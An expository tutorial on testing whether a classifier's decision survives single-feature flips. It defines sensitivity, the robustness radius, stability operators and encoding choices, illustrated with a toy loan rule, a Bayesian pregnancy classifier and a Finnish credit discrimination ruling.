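# Stability of a classifier's decision when single features are flipped: definitions and tests

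## Classifiers as functions, and a loan example

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes. A bank's scoring program sorts loan applications into those to accept and those to reject, and a diagnostic program sorts patients by whether they probably have a disease. A classifier uses a fixed list of features, such as whether the applicant has a job. An *instance* assigns a value to every feature, and the *decision* on that instance is the class the classifier gives it. A decision is *stable* when no change to a single feature alters it.

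Classifiers work in different ways. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and branches on the result. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees. A Bayesian network computes probabilities, and a neural network computes layers of weighted sums. These differences don't matter in themselves for a stability test. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes each of these classifiers as "essentially a function" from instances to classes. If there are n features and each takes only the values yes and no (1 and 0 from here on), there are 2ⁿ instances, and in principle one could write down the whole classifier as a table with 2ⁿ rows. Two classifiers with the same table have the same stable decisions, even if one is a neural network and the other is three lines of code. This view requires only that the same instance always gets the same decision. A program that draws random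 numbers or uses information outside its list of features is not a function of those features, and a flip test on it could give misleading results.

Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, first published in 2003, use a network that links pregnancy to a urine test, a blood test and a scan. Given a patient's results, the classifier computes the probability of pregnancy and answers yes if it is at least 0.9. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. It starts from the log-odds of pregnancy before any test, adds a fixed weight for each result, and compares the total with log(0.9/0.1), about 2.197. The three tests have only eight possible sets of results, so a table of eight answers can replace the calculation. The answer is yes if the scan is positive or if the blood and urine tests are both positive, and no otherwise.

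The network's parameters can change considerably without changing any of the eight decisions. The lowest total among the instances that get a yes is 3.327, and the highest among those that get a no is 0.619, so the threshold lies in a wide gap. The network sets the probability of pregnancy before testing at 0.87, but Chan and Darwiche calculate that any value from 0.684 to just under 0.970 would give the same classifier. A better urine test, with its false-negative rate cut from 0.27 to 0.1 and its false-positive rate from 0.107 to 0.05, would also leave every decision unchanged. These calculations measure how robust the decision for a given patient is to changes in the model, whereas a stability test keeps the model fixed and changes one of the patient's results.

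Models with more features have larger tables, which soon become too large to write out. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, discusses a neural network that distinguishes the digit 0 from the digit 1 in images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. Each image has 256 yes/no features, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible instances, a number with 78 digits. The network still determines every entry in the table, and much of stability testing consists of answering questions about such a table without writing it out.

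A classifier with numeric features can often still be written as a finite table, even though a feature such as age can take infinitely many values. One of the decision trees in Darwiche's 2023 tutorial uses a patient's age and body mass index, but it compares age only with 18 and 40, and body mass index only with 25, 27 and 30. Two patients aged 45 and 60 with the same body mass index therefore always get the same decision. The three age bands and four body mass index bands give twelve cases for the table to list.

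### Instances as corners of a cube

With three yes/no features, an instance is a string of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. The eight strings can be placed at the corners of a cube so that an edge joins two corners exactly when their digits differ in one position. Two instances joined by an edge are *adjacent*, and moving along an edge means *flipping* one feature, or changing it to its other value. Each corner has three edges, one for each feature. Adding a fourth feature gives two copies of the cube, one for each value of the new feature, with an edge joining each corner to the matching corner in the other copy. Repeating this construction up to n features gives 2ⁿ corners, each with n neighbours.

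The picture goes back to *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950), which dealt with errors in computing machines. An error in one digit moves a string to an adjacent corner of the cube, and d errors move it at most d edges away. So Hamming defined the distance between two strings, now called the *Hamming distance*, as the number of positions in which they differ, which is also the number of edges on the shortest path between them. For example, the distance between 100 and 111 is 2.

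Hamming's remedy was to use only corners that lie at least two edges apart, so that any single error lands on an unused corner and the machine can detect it. In a loan application, nearly every corner of the cube describes a possible applicant, so a form with one wrong digit is usually a valid form for a different applicant. If we give the corners the classifier accepts one colour and those it rejects another, the error changes the decision only when the corners for the correct and incorrect forms have different colours.

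### The lender's rule

The example that follows comes from Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*. A lender's classifier reads four yes/no features of an applicant: whether the applicant is employed, is male, owns property, and lives in the city centre. It accepts exactly when the applicant is employed and, in addition, is male or owns property. In symbols:

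accept = employed AND (male OR owner)

The address feature (centre) does not appear in the formula. The four features give sixteen instances, which form eight pairs that differ only in the address, and both members of a pair always get the same decision. We can therefore drop the feature and work with the ordinary cube of the other three. A trained network has no such formula to inspect, so someone has to establish by analysis that a feature is irrelevant. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers (2021)* treats this as a separate verification query, which can expose bias when a class turns out to depend on a feature that should be irrelevant.

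The table gives the whole classifier. The digits of an instance stand for employed, male and owner, in that order. The last column lists the results of flipping each digit, in the same order.

| Instance | Employed | Male | Owner | Decision | Adjacent instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | reject | 100, 010, 001 |
| 001 | no | no | yes | reject | 101, 011, 000 |
| 010 | no | yes | no | reject | 110, 000, 011 |
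| 011 | no | yes | yes | reject | 111, 001, 010 |
| 100 (Alice) | yes | no | no | reject | 000, 110, 101 |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | accept | 001, 111, 100 |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | accept | 010, 100, 111 |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | accept | 011, 101, 110 |

Alice has a job, is not male, and rents her flat, so her features are 100 and the lender rejects her. Flipping only her job gives 000, which the lender also rejects. Flipping only her sex gives 110, and flipping only her home ownership gives 101, both of which the lender accepts. For an applicant at 000, no single flip would change the rejection, because all three neighbours are rejected too.

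As Liu and Lorini observe, gender is hard to change, so buying property is the more practical of Alice's two flips if she wants to satisfy the rule. She could instead contest the decision as biased.

No sensible lender would write a rule that uses gender so openly, but a classifier trained on past lending decisions could depend on gender in the same way without anyone having written such a rule. This toy example is useful because anyone can check a claim about it by hand against its eight rows.

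### Reasons to test single flips

The plainest reason to test a decision's stability is to find fragile decisions. Darwiche's 2020 paper uses the example of a lender that has declined an applicant called Maya to examine whether reversing the decision would require many changes to her application. If one change would reverse it, the case is close, which the word "reject" alone doesn't show, and a human reviewer might reasonably look at it again.

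Data-entry errors are a more practical reason to study stability. Suppose a clerk forgets to tick the ownership box for an employed woman who owns her home, instance 101. The classifier receives 100 and rejects her. The same mistake for an employed man who owns his home changes 111 to 110, but he still gets the loan. A wrong address does not affect anyone's decision. A lender that knows which single flips change which decisions can therefore double-check only the relevant boxes on the relevant forms, which is cheaper than checking everything.

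Applicants can also give false answers on purpose. Alice could get the loan with one false tick in the ownership box, but the applicant at 000 would have to lie twice, because the nearest accepted corners, 110 and 101, are both two edges away. When applicants fill in the forms themselves, decisions that one unverified answer can reverse are the easiest to manipulate.

Only the last reason has legal weight. Some features, such as gender, are *protected*, meaning that a decision is not supposed to depend on them. Darwiche calls a decision biased if changing only protected features would change it. One flip can prove bias, and it does in Alice's case, because a male applicant who matched her in every other respect would get the loan.

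In a similar real case from Finland, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for an online purchase. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company based the refusal solely on his age, gender, mother tongue (Finnish) and rural place of residence. The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal remarked that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Flipping either of these protected features alone would therefore have changed the decision. The tribunal prohibited the company from repeating the practice, in a decision that EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates to 21 March 2018. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* adds that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and attached a conditional fine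 of 100,000 euros. The flips were not the legal test, since the tribunal objected to scoring the man by group statistics without looking at his own finances, but they are very clear evidence that the protected features made the difference.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers counted the flips that change a function's output long before they studied loan classifiers. A function from strings of 0s and 1s to a single 0 or 1 is a *Boolean function*, and its *sensitivity* at a given input is the number of single flips that change the output there. *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture (2019)* compares the input to n switches wired to one light bulb. The sensitivity is the number of switches that would each, if flipped alone from their present positions, turn the bulb on or off. Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov (2010), in *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture*, trace the notion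 to work from 1982 on parallel computers, which became the joint paper by Cook, Dwork and Reischuk (1986), *Upper and Lower Time Bounds for Parallel Random Access Machines*. In their model, many processors may read the same memory cell at once, but no two may write to it at once. The number of steps such a machine needs to compute a function grows at least with the logarithm of the function's highest sensitivity. For example, the function that outputs 1 if any of its n bits is 1 has sensitivity n when all the bits are 0, because every single flip changes the output. Computing it therefore takes time at least on the order of log n, however many processors are used. Sensitivity later became the subject of a well-known conjecture about how it relates to other measures of complexity. Huang (2019) proved the conjecture in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*,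 using an argument about the cube whose corners are the n-bit inputs.

The study of classifiers as functions grew out of work on Bayesian networks. Chan and Darwiche showed how to compile a simple network classifier into a diagram that makes the same decision on every instance. They wanted to determine whether two networks were the same classifier and, if not, on how many instances the networks disagreed. Shih, Choi and Darwiche used such diagrams in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) to verify how a classifier behaves, with case studies from medical diagnosis and educational assessment.

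## Defining stability and the robustness radius

Let f be a classifier that reads n yes/no features, and let f(x) be its decision on the instance x. Flipping feature i of x gives the adjacent instance x⁽ⁱ⁾. Feature i is *critical* at x if flipping it alone changes the decision, that is, if f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(x). The *sensitivity* of x, written s(x), is the number of critical features at x, and x is *stable* if s(x) = 0. The definitions also work for more than two classes. If the lender could refer an application to a human as well as accept or reject it, a feature would be critical if flipping it changed the decision to either of the other two.

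Whether a feature is critical depends on the values of the others. Under the lender's rule, accept = employed AND (male OR owner), employment is critical for an employed homeowner and sex is not. The reverse is true for Alice.

Papers on Boolean functions use other words for the same things. *On the distribution of sensitivities of symmetric Boolean functions* (2023) calls adjacent instances neighbours, and *Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* (2020) calls a critical feature a "sensitive" bit. Cook and colleagues originally called sensitivity "critical complexity", according to *New separation between s(f) and bs(f)* (2011). More confusingly, these papers mostly study the sensitivity of a whole function, which is the highest s(x) that any input reaches. The function x₁ AND x₂ has sensitivity 2, because flipping either digit of 11 changes the output. But the input 00 is stable,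 since no single flip takes it to 11. A tester therefore can't determine from a function's sensitivity whether a particular applicant's decision is stable, unless the sensitivity is zero, in which case the function is constant.

### The robustness radius

Besides sensitivity, a tester can measure how many flips it takes to change the decision at all. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, define the robustness of a decision as the Hamming distance from the instance to the nearest instance with a different decision:

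r(x) = min d(x, x′), over all instances x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The *robustness radius* r(x) is the smallest number of features that must be flipped in x to change the classifier's decision. A constant classifier's decision never changes, so Shi and colleagues set its radius to infinity at every instance. For any other classifier, r(x) is a whole number from 1 to n, the number of features. It can't be 0, because flipping no features leaves x unchanged. It equals 1 exactly when flipping a single feature changes the decision, which means that x has a critical feature. An instance is therefore stable, with s(x) = 0, exactly when r(x) ≥ 2.

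For the loan classifier, the two measures come out as follows. The digits again stand for employed, male and owner.

| Instance | Decision | Critical features | Sensitivity s(x) | Radius r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | reject | none | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | reject | employed | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | reject | employed | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | reject | employed | 1 | 1 |
| 100 (Alice) | reject | male, owner | 2 | 1 |
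| 101 | accept | employed, owner | 2 | 1 |
| 110 | accept | employed, male | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | accept | employed | 1 | 1 |

Only 000 is stable, with a radius of 2. Every acceptance is unstable because the lender accepts nobody without a job, so employment is critical for everyone it accepts. The same holds for any classifier with a strict requirement for one of its decisions. This instability is not necessarily a defect, since a lender may well want the loss of a job to reverse an acceptance.

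Instances 111 and 110 show why a tester may want both numbers. Each has radius 1, so the two acceptances are equally fragile by that measure. But an employed man who owns his home loses the loan only if his employment changes, while an employed man who rents loses it if either his employment or his sex changes. If a clerk gets exactly one of the three boxes wrong, with each equally likely, the decision changes with probability 1/3 for 111 and 2/3 for 110.

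The radius can distinguish instances that have the same sensitivity. For example, if a classifier accepts an application only when all twenty boxes are ticked, an application with eighteen ticks and one with no ticks both have sensitivity 0, but the first has radius 2 and the second has radius 20.

Both measures can be defined using sets of features that flip together. *Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* defines a *block* as a set of features, and calls it sensitive for x if flipping the whole block changes the output. Then s(x) is the number of sensitive blocks with one member, and r(x) is the size of the smallest sensitive block. A third measure, *block sensitivity*, is the largest number of sensitive blocks of which no two share a feature. At 000 the sensitive blocks are {employed, male}, {employed, owner} and the set of all three features. They all contain employment,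 so the block sensitivity is 1, although the sensitivity is 0. Hatami and colleagues trace block sensitivity to Nisan, who modified the definition of sensitivity to characterise exactly how many steps the parallel machines of Cook and colleagues need. Block sensitivity would be useless as a stability test, because every instance has at least one sensitive block unless the classifier is constant.

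Determining stability also requires less knowledge of the classifier than determining the radius, because stability depends on only n + 1 rows of the table, while the radius can depend on any row. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, represent an opaque classifier by the set of all functions that fit what an observer has learned about it, and the observer knows whatever holds for every function in the set. Suppose that an auditor knows only that the lender rejects 000, 100, 010 and 001. The other four rows are unknown, so sixteen functions fit. The auditor knows that 000 is stable because it is stable in all sixteen. The auditor does not know the radius, which is 2 in fourteen of the functions, 3 in the one that accepts only 111, and infinite in the one that rejects everybody.

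### Conventions that shift the result by one

Shi and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest instance with a different decision. Others use the largest distance within which nothing changes, which is smaller by one, so 000 scores 1 instead of 2, and Alice scores 0 instead of 1. Esteves (2025), in *A Logic of Stability*, applies this second convention to possible worlds instead of loan applications, and calls a statement stable to degree ε at a world if it is true at every world within distance ε. For example, "I have more than 0 euros" is more stable than "I have more than 10 euros" because a person's finances must change more to make it false.

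The wording doesn't always show which convention is in use. Shi and colleagues call an instance "k-robust" if r(x) = k, so Alice's rejection is 1-robust. A reader used to the other convention would conclude that it survives any one flip, when either of two single flips reverses it.

The choice between > and ≥ causes the same trouble. The condition r(x) > 1 tests stability under single flips, whereas every instance satisfies r(x) ≥ 1. A counterexample to r(x) > k may be at distance exactly k, but a counterexample to r(x) ≥ k must be closer than that. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, counts two inputs as similar if their distance is strictly less than a threshold ε. With Hamming distance and ε = 1, each instance is similar only to itself, so ε must exceed 1 for inputs that differ by a single flip to count as similar.

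The quickest way to find out which distance a program reports is to run it on an instance with a known critical feature, such as Alice. If it returns 1, it is reporting the distance to the nearest different decision, and if it returns 0, it is reporting the largest safe distance. Constant classifiers need a separate check, because a program that reports the largest safe distance may return n where Shi and colleagues give infinity.

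The word "stability" also has unrelated uses in machine learning. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example has little effect on the model it produces. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) apply the term to explanations that select the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction. They call a selection "hard-stable" with radius r if adding up to r further features to it never changes the prediction. In one of their examples, a network recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from a selection of image regions, but adding three more regions changes the prediction to "coral reef". Their radius is the largest number of additional features that can be revealed to the model with no risk of changing its prediction, and does not count features whose values change.

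### Stability as a logical operator

Stability has so far been a property of an instance, but it is also useful to treat it as an operation on statements. Let φ be any statement that is true of some instances and false of others, such as "the lender rejects this application", and let Sφ be the statement "φ holds at this instance and at every adjacent one". An instance with decision c is stable exactly when S(the decision is c) is true of it.

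Applying S to a set keeps only the instances whose neighbours are all in the set. The lender rejects 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, and applying S to these five instances leaves only 000. Applying S to the three accepted instances leaves none.

In image processing, the same operation is called *erosion* and wears a shape away from its edge. *Morphologic for knowledge dynamics* (2018) applies it to logical formulas by identifying a formula with the set of cases in which it is true. An erosion of size n keeps a case only if every case within Hamming distance n of it is in the set, and S is the erosion of size 1. *Explanatory relations in arbitrary logics based on satisfaction systems, cutting and retraction* (2018) includes an example in which a single step leaves no cases, as happens with the loan acceptances. *Abstract Mathematical morphology based on structuring element* (2020) cites earlier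 work showing that the standard operator for "necessarily" in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, is an erosion. S is an operator of this kind, with "necessarily" restricted to what one flip can bring about.

Applying S twice gives SSφ, which is true at x if Sφ is true at x and at all its neighbours, and hence if φ is true at x, at its neighbours and at their neighbours. In general, k applications of S cover exactly the instances within distance k of x. If x′ differs from x in at most k features, flipping those features one at a time leads from x to x′ in at most k steps, and each application of S covers one step. Conversely, k steps can't lead to an instance that differs in more than k features. The robustness radius is therefore the smallest k for which applying S k times to the decision gives a statement that is false at x. For 000, S(reject) is true and SS(reject) is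 false, so the radius is 2, as shown in the table.

The argument assumes that the table contains all 2ⁿ instances. Liu and Lorini's framework also allows tables with gaps, for example where a form rules out a pregnant man. If a form ruled out both 100 and 010, then 110 would still be at distance 2 from 000, but no two permitted single flips would connect them, so applying S twice at 000 would not reach 110.

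On a complete table, S removes at least one instance from every set that is neither empty nor the whole table. This is because any instance in the set can be turned into one outside it by flipping features one at a time. At some point, a flip turns an instance inside the set into one outside, and S removes the one inside. If a classifier isn't constant, repeatedly applying S to its accepted instances therefore leaves fewer each time, until none remain after at most n applications. The number of instances that remain after each application shows how deep inside the accepted region its members lie.

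Liu and Lorini provide a language in which S can be spelled out. For a set X of features, their formula [X]φ is true at an instance if φ is true at every instance that agrees with it on X. Write F for the set of all features. Then [F∖{i}]φ, where F∖{i} means every feature except i, says that φ holds whatever the value of feature i, all other features being equal. That covers the instance itself and its neighbour x⁽ⁱ⁾. Joining one such formula for each feature gives the stability operator:

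Sφ = [F∖{1}]φ AND [F∖{2}]φ AND … AND [F∖{n}]φ

For Alice, [F∖{employed}]reject is true, but [F∖{male}]reject and [F∖{owner}]reject are false. S(reject) is therefore false, and her critical features are male and owner. For 000, all three parts are true, so S(reject) is true.

The formula also shows why applying S repeatedly strengthens the condition. Repeating [F∖{i}] has no effect, because once feature i is free, freeing it again adds no instances. But [F∖{i}] followed by [F∖{j}] frees both features, so it is equivalent to [F∖{i, j}]. Two applications of S therefore cover every pair of features, and k applications are equivalent to requiring [F∖Y]φ for every set Y of k features.

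The operator in Esteves's logic also has a fixed range, but repeating it has no effect. Esteves represents a world as a sequence of events that did or did not happen, and sets the distance between two worlds at 1/2ᵐ, where m is the first place at which their histories differ. With this distance, if y is within ε of x and z is within ε of y, then z is within ε of x, so a second step reaches nothing new. With Hamming distance, a second step can reach further, since going from 000 to 100 and then to 110 takes one flip each time but ends two flips from the start. If we measured loan applications in Esteves's way, flipping employment, the first digit, would move an applicant by 1/2, and flipping ownership, the third, by only 1/8. That makes sense for histories, where an early divergence matters more, but the order of the boxes on a form is arbitrary.

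### A topological account of robustness

Some logics of robustness drop the fixed range. In *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026), a modeller first specifies a *topology*, a family of sets of instances called open sets. The family must include the empty set, the set of all instances, the intersection of any two of its members, and the union of any number of them. A statement φ then holds robustly at x, written Rφ, if some open set contains x and φ is true throughout that set.

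Unlike S, R has the same effect applied twice as applied once, so RRφ is equivalent to Rφ. If Rφ is true at x, then x lies in an open set U throughout which φ is true. U also contains each of its other points, so Rφ is true throughout U, and therefore RRφ is true at x.

The idea comes from spaces without a smallest distance. Take a classifier that reads one number and accepts it if it is above 0.5. Every accepted number has a margin within which the decision stays the same. The margin is 0.1 for 0.6 and 0.001 for 0.501. It shrinks towards the threshold but never reaches zero for an accepted number, so every acceptance is robust in the topological sense. The number 0.5 is rejected and has no margin, because there are accepted numbers arbitrarily close to it. Hornischer calls this kind of robustness *non-uniform*, since each input may have its own range, and contrasts it with *uniform* robustness,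 in which one range applies to all inputs. Stability under single flips is uniform because the range is one flip for every input.

On yes/no features, every decision satisfies the non-uniform version. It requires only some distance ε > 0 such that all instances closer than ε get the same decision. With Hamming distance we can choose ε = 1/2, and no other instance is that close. Alice's rejection would therefore count as robust, as would every decision of any other classifier. In topological terms, Hamming distance makes every set of instances in a finite table open, which is called the *discrete* topology. Pichler and Tagliaferri note that Rφ and φ then coincide.

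The ordinary notion of distance is also inadequate for defining stability when features are numeric. Hornischer considers a neural network that computes the probability that an image shows a stop sign and answers yes if it exceeds 0.9. Typical networks compute continuous functions, so a small enough change to the pixels of an accepted image leaves the probability above 0.9. Every yes therefore counts as robust, even if the engineers trained the network badly and the safe change is far too small to matter in practice. Hornischer suggests using a coarser topology, with fewer open sets, that reflects which images people find similar.

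Pichler and Tagliaferri take up that suggestion. Their modeller labels some instances as clear cases of a class, and the topology is the smallest one in which the set of clear cases is open. In their example, a model classifies five images of handwritten digits as 8 and three as 7, and the modeller marks three of the 8s as clear. The only open sets are then the empty set, the set of those three images and the set of all eight, so the model's answer is robust only for the three clear 8s. Those three are also the only images with two clearly closed circles. The logic can express that every robust 8 has two clear circles, although not every 8 does.

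This approach captures a modeller's distinction between clear and borderline cases, and the properties that the clear cases share. The decision on a clear case can still change when one feature is flipped, because the construction requires only that the classifier accept the instances marked as clear acceptances, and doesn't check their neighbours. Suppose that a loan officer marks 111 as the one clear acceptance because an employed man with property satisfies every condition in the rule. With {111} as an open set, the acceptance of 111 is robust, even though the man would be refused the loan if he lost his job.

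No choice of open sets can reproduce S on the loan table, because applying R twice gives the same result as applying it once, whereas S(reject) is true at 000 and SS(reject) is false there. Requiring every open set to contain all the neighbours of its members does not help. An open set that contains one instance would then also contain its neighbours, their neighbours, and eventually the whole table. The only open sets would be the empty set and the whole table, so a classifier's decisions would be robust only if the classifier were constant. A guarantee about a given number of changed features therefore requires the operator with a fixed range.

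That guarantee is reasonable to require at a single instance, but Hornischer shows that requiring it at every instance is too much. If a classifier must make a certain decision robustly whenever it makes it, and any input can be reached from any other by small steps, then the classifier must make that decision on every input or on none. The proof uses the same walk from one instance to another that shows why S shrinks a set.

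Hornischer therefore also considers a probabilistic version, in which most similar inputs, rather than all of them, must get the same decision. Suppose we apply it to single flips, with equal weight on the instance and each of its neighbours and a threshold of 0.7. The acceptance of 111 passes, because three of the four instances are acceptances, and the acceptance of 110 fails, because only two are. With these weights the share of unchanged decisions is 1 − s(x)/(n + 1), so the test amounts to a limit on sensitivity. However, a decision that the classifier does not make can also pass. If a lender accepted anyone with at least one box ticked, it would reject 000 but accept all three neighbours, so "accept" would pass the threshold at 000. A tester should therefore apply the probabilistic version only to the decision that the instance actually gets.

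## Deciding which changes count

Every feature of the loan classifier has a yes/no value, so it can change in only one way. Many real classifiers also use categories, such as blood type, and numbers, such as income. Before testing the stability of such a classifier, a tester has to decide which instances count as adjacent, because the same decision can be stable under one choice and unstable under another.

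### Features with more than two values

The simplest rule is that a feature may change to any other allowed value. If feature i has dᵢ allowed values, it can change in dᵢ − 1 ways, so the number of adjacent instances is

(d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (dₙ − 1)

An instance with n yes/no features has n adjacent instances. When a feature has more than two values, changing it to any other value counts as one change. A form with one yes/no question, five regions and ten income bands therefore gives each instance 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 adjacent instances. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) uses this rule to extend the robustness radius to these features. It counts how many features differ and ignores by how much.

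If a feature's values are ordered, the tester can instead allow changes only to the next value up or down. The income band then contributes at most two adjacent instances rather than nine.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) illustrates the difference with a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

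| Temperature | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading goes to the cinema. If temperature can change to any other value, it is critical, because the friend would go to the beach on a hot day. If it can move only one step, to mild, the friend still goes to the cinema, so temperature is not critical. The activities have no natural order, so only the rule that allows any other value makes sense for them.

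The choice of rule depends on which errors could occur in the data. The "next value" rule suits readings from a slightly inaccurate thermometer, while the "any other value" rule suits entries that a clerk picks from a menu, since the clerk could select any wrong line. A decision that is stable under the "any other value" rule is also stable under the "next value" rule, but the reverse need not hold. Under the "next value" rule, the radius counts steps rather than features, so going from freezing to hot counts as two changes.

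When a feature has more than two values, some changes to it may alter the decision while others don't. A feature is critical if at least one change alters the decision. Amgoud and Cooper also study a stricter condition, under which every change alters it. On a mild day with a climber, both features meet the stricter condition. On the freezing day with the reader, neither does, since changing only the weather to mild, or only the preference to climbing, would still lead to the cinema. Both features are critical in both instances, but the decision changes in all four of the climber's adjacent instances and in only two of the reader's four. A tester who looked only for features that meet the stricter condition would wrongly call the reader's decision stable.

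Sometimes the tester doesn't need to run the classifier on every value. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) covers classifiers that sum the outputs of one-question trees. Each categorical feature affects the sum separately, so the method finds the most damaging value for each feature on its own, then combines the worst effects of up to a chosen number of features. Setting that number to one gives the single-change test.

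### Numeric features and thresholds

Each interval between thresholds can count as one value of a numeric feature, like the age bands in Darwiche's decision tree. A feature with m different thresholds has m + 1 intervals, so it can change in m ways. If all the features are numeric, adding up each feature's different thresholds therefore gives the number of adjacent instances under the "any other value" rule. This number can be large. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) test sets of trees with up to 712 threshold comparisons for census data and 4,597 for images of handwritten digits.

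The intervals don't show how far a number has moved. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) gives a loan example in which income runs from 0 to 1,000, and an applicant with an income of 500 falls in an interval from 300 up to 600. A rise to 550 makes no difference to the trees. A fall from 300 to 299 counts as a change of value, and so does a fall from 500 to 0. A lender presumably wants its decision to depend on whether an applicant has lost all their income, so a decision that is unstable under the "any other value" rule may be what the lender intended.

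Naik and colleagues limit how far a feature's value can move by encoding it with one bit per threshold and restricting how many bits can change. Each bit is 1 if the value is below its threshold. For a feature with thresholds 3 and 4, the code is 11 below 3, 01 from 3 up to 4, and 00 from 4 upwards. The code 10 is impossible, since a number below 3 is also below 4. Moving to an adjacent interval flips one bit, and moving from the lowest interval to the highest flips two. All their experiments allow one bit to change, so they cover only moves to an adjacent interval. Robustness to changes of "distance 1" in this sense is a much weaker claim than robustness to any new value of the feature.

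Even moving a feature to the next interval can take a tiny or a large change, depending on where the thresholds lie. A tester who cares about actual amounts can set a tolerance in the feature's own units, such as 20 units of income. Zhao and colleagues set a tolerance for each unprotected feature, but they let all of these features change at once, which goes beyond a single-feature test.

The size of the change in the classifier's output may matter too. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, describe a television recommender that takes three numbers and recommends a programme if its score is at least zero. Raising the first number in the input (6, 4, 14) to 8 lowers the score from 10.1 to −9.9, which turns a near-certain yes into a near-certain no. Raising the third number in (6, 2, 14) to 17 also reverses the decision, but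 the score only moves from −1.1 to 0.7. Ahmad and colleagues therefore add a margin p, and count a reversal only if the probability of a yes is at least 0.5 + p for one input and at most 0.5 − p for the other. A margin of 0.2 excludes the second reversal, because its scores correspond to probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.67.

Such a margin is useful in an audit of a whole model. Zhao and colleagues point out that if numeric features can change within a tolerance and the decision depends on them at all, some inputs will lie close enough to the boundary to cross it. A margin is harder to justify in a test of one person's application, because an applicant the lender narrowly rejects still doesn't get the loan.

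### Categories coded as bits

Many learning programs accept only numbers, so developers often give each category its own bit. With three regions, north becomes 100, south 010 and west 001. In this *one-hot* encoding, exactly one bit is 1. Flipping one bit of 100 gives 000, 110 or 101, none of which represents a region. Changing the applicant's region from north to south takes two flips, clearing the first bit and setting the second.

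When three bits encode an applicant's region and exactly one of them is 1, flipping any single bit produces a code that matches no region. A test that flips single bits therefore cannot show whether the region matters. Suppose a classifier accepts an applicant exactly when the south bit is 1 and the north bit is 0. It rejects the code for north, 100, and all three codes one flip away, so the rejection looks stable, but it would accept the same applicant from the south. The test can also make the region look important when it isn't. A classifier that accepts when exactly one of the three bits is 1 accepts applicants from every region, yet each bit looks critical because flipping it leads to a rejection. A trained model's outputs on impossible codes are especially likely to be misleading, because its training data contained no such codes.

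The remedy is to change the region and then rewrite all its bits together. If a verification program searches over bits, the tester has to add a rule that exactly one bit in each group is 1. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) adds such a rule to a program that analyses decision trees. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses constraints for the same purpose, and sets the cost of changing one category to the sum of the costs of the two bit changes. A limit on total cost meant to allow one category change must therefore cover both bits.

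Adding the rule while still allowing only one bit to flip makes the result worse, because the program then finds no permitted change of region and reports that the region is never critical.

### Impossible combinations

A one-hot encoding is an example of a *domain constraint*, a rule about which combinations of values can occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give other examples, such as university courses with prerequisites. They treat the classifier as a partial function that is undefined on impossible instances.

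In one example, a company decides whether to interview graduates based on which of four courses they took: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. It would interview a student who took all of them except logic. Flipping the probability feature changes the decision to a rejection, but no such student exists, because probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence. The course rules permit only two single changes, adding logic or dropping knowledge representation, and neither changes the decision. The decision is therefore stable if we count only changes that produce a possible student.

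The loan table changes in a similar way if the lender records property ownership only for applicants with a job. Instances 001 and 011 then disappear, leaving six. As before, 000 is stable. The acceptance of 111 becomes stable too, because its only critical feature was employment, and flipping it gave 011, which is no longer in the table. So two of the six instances are stable, compared with one of eight in the full table.

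The employed homeowner is no safer than before. If he loses his job, the ownership entry disappears too, so the form changes from 111 to 010 and the lender rejects him. If the tester wants to measure the effects of events such as losing a job, the test should count this combined change as one. If the concern is a clerk making a single error on a form that blocks impossible entries, then 111 is stable.

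If a program needs a decision for every row, including the impossible ones, the safe choice is to give each impossible instance the same decision as the instance under test, so that it cannot be a counterexample. Rejecting all the impossible instances would make 111 unstable again, and accepting them all would make 000 unstable, because its neighbour 001 would be accepted. Gorji and Rubin make this choice too when they look for the feature values that guarantee a decision. They show that treating impossible instances as rejections when explaining an acceptance can add unnecessary conditions to the explanation.

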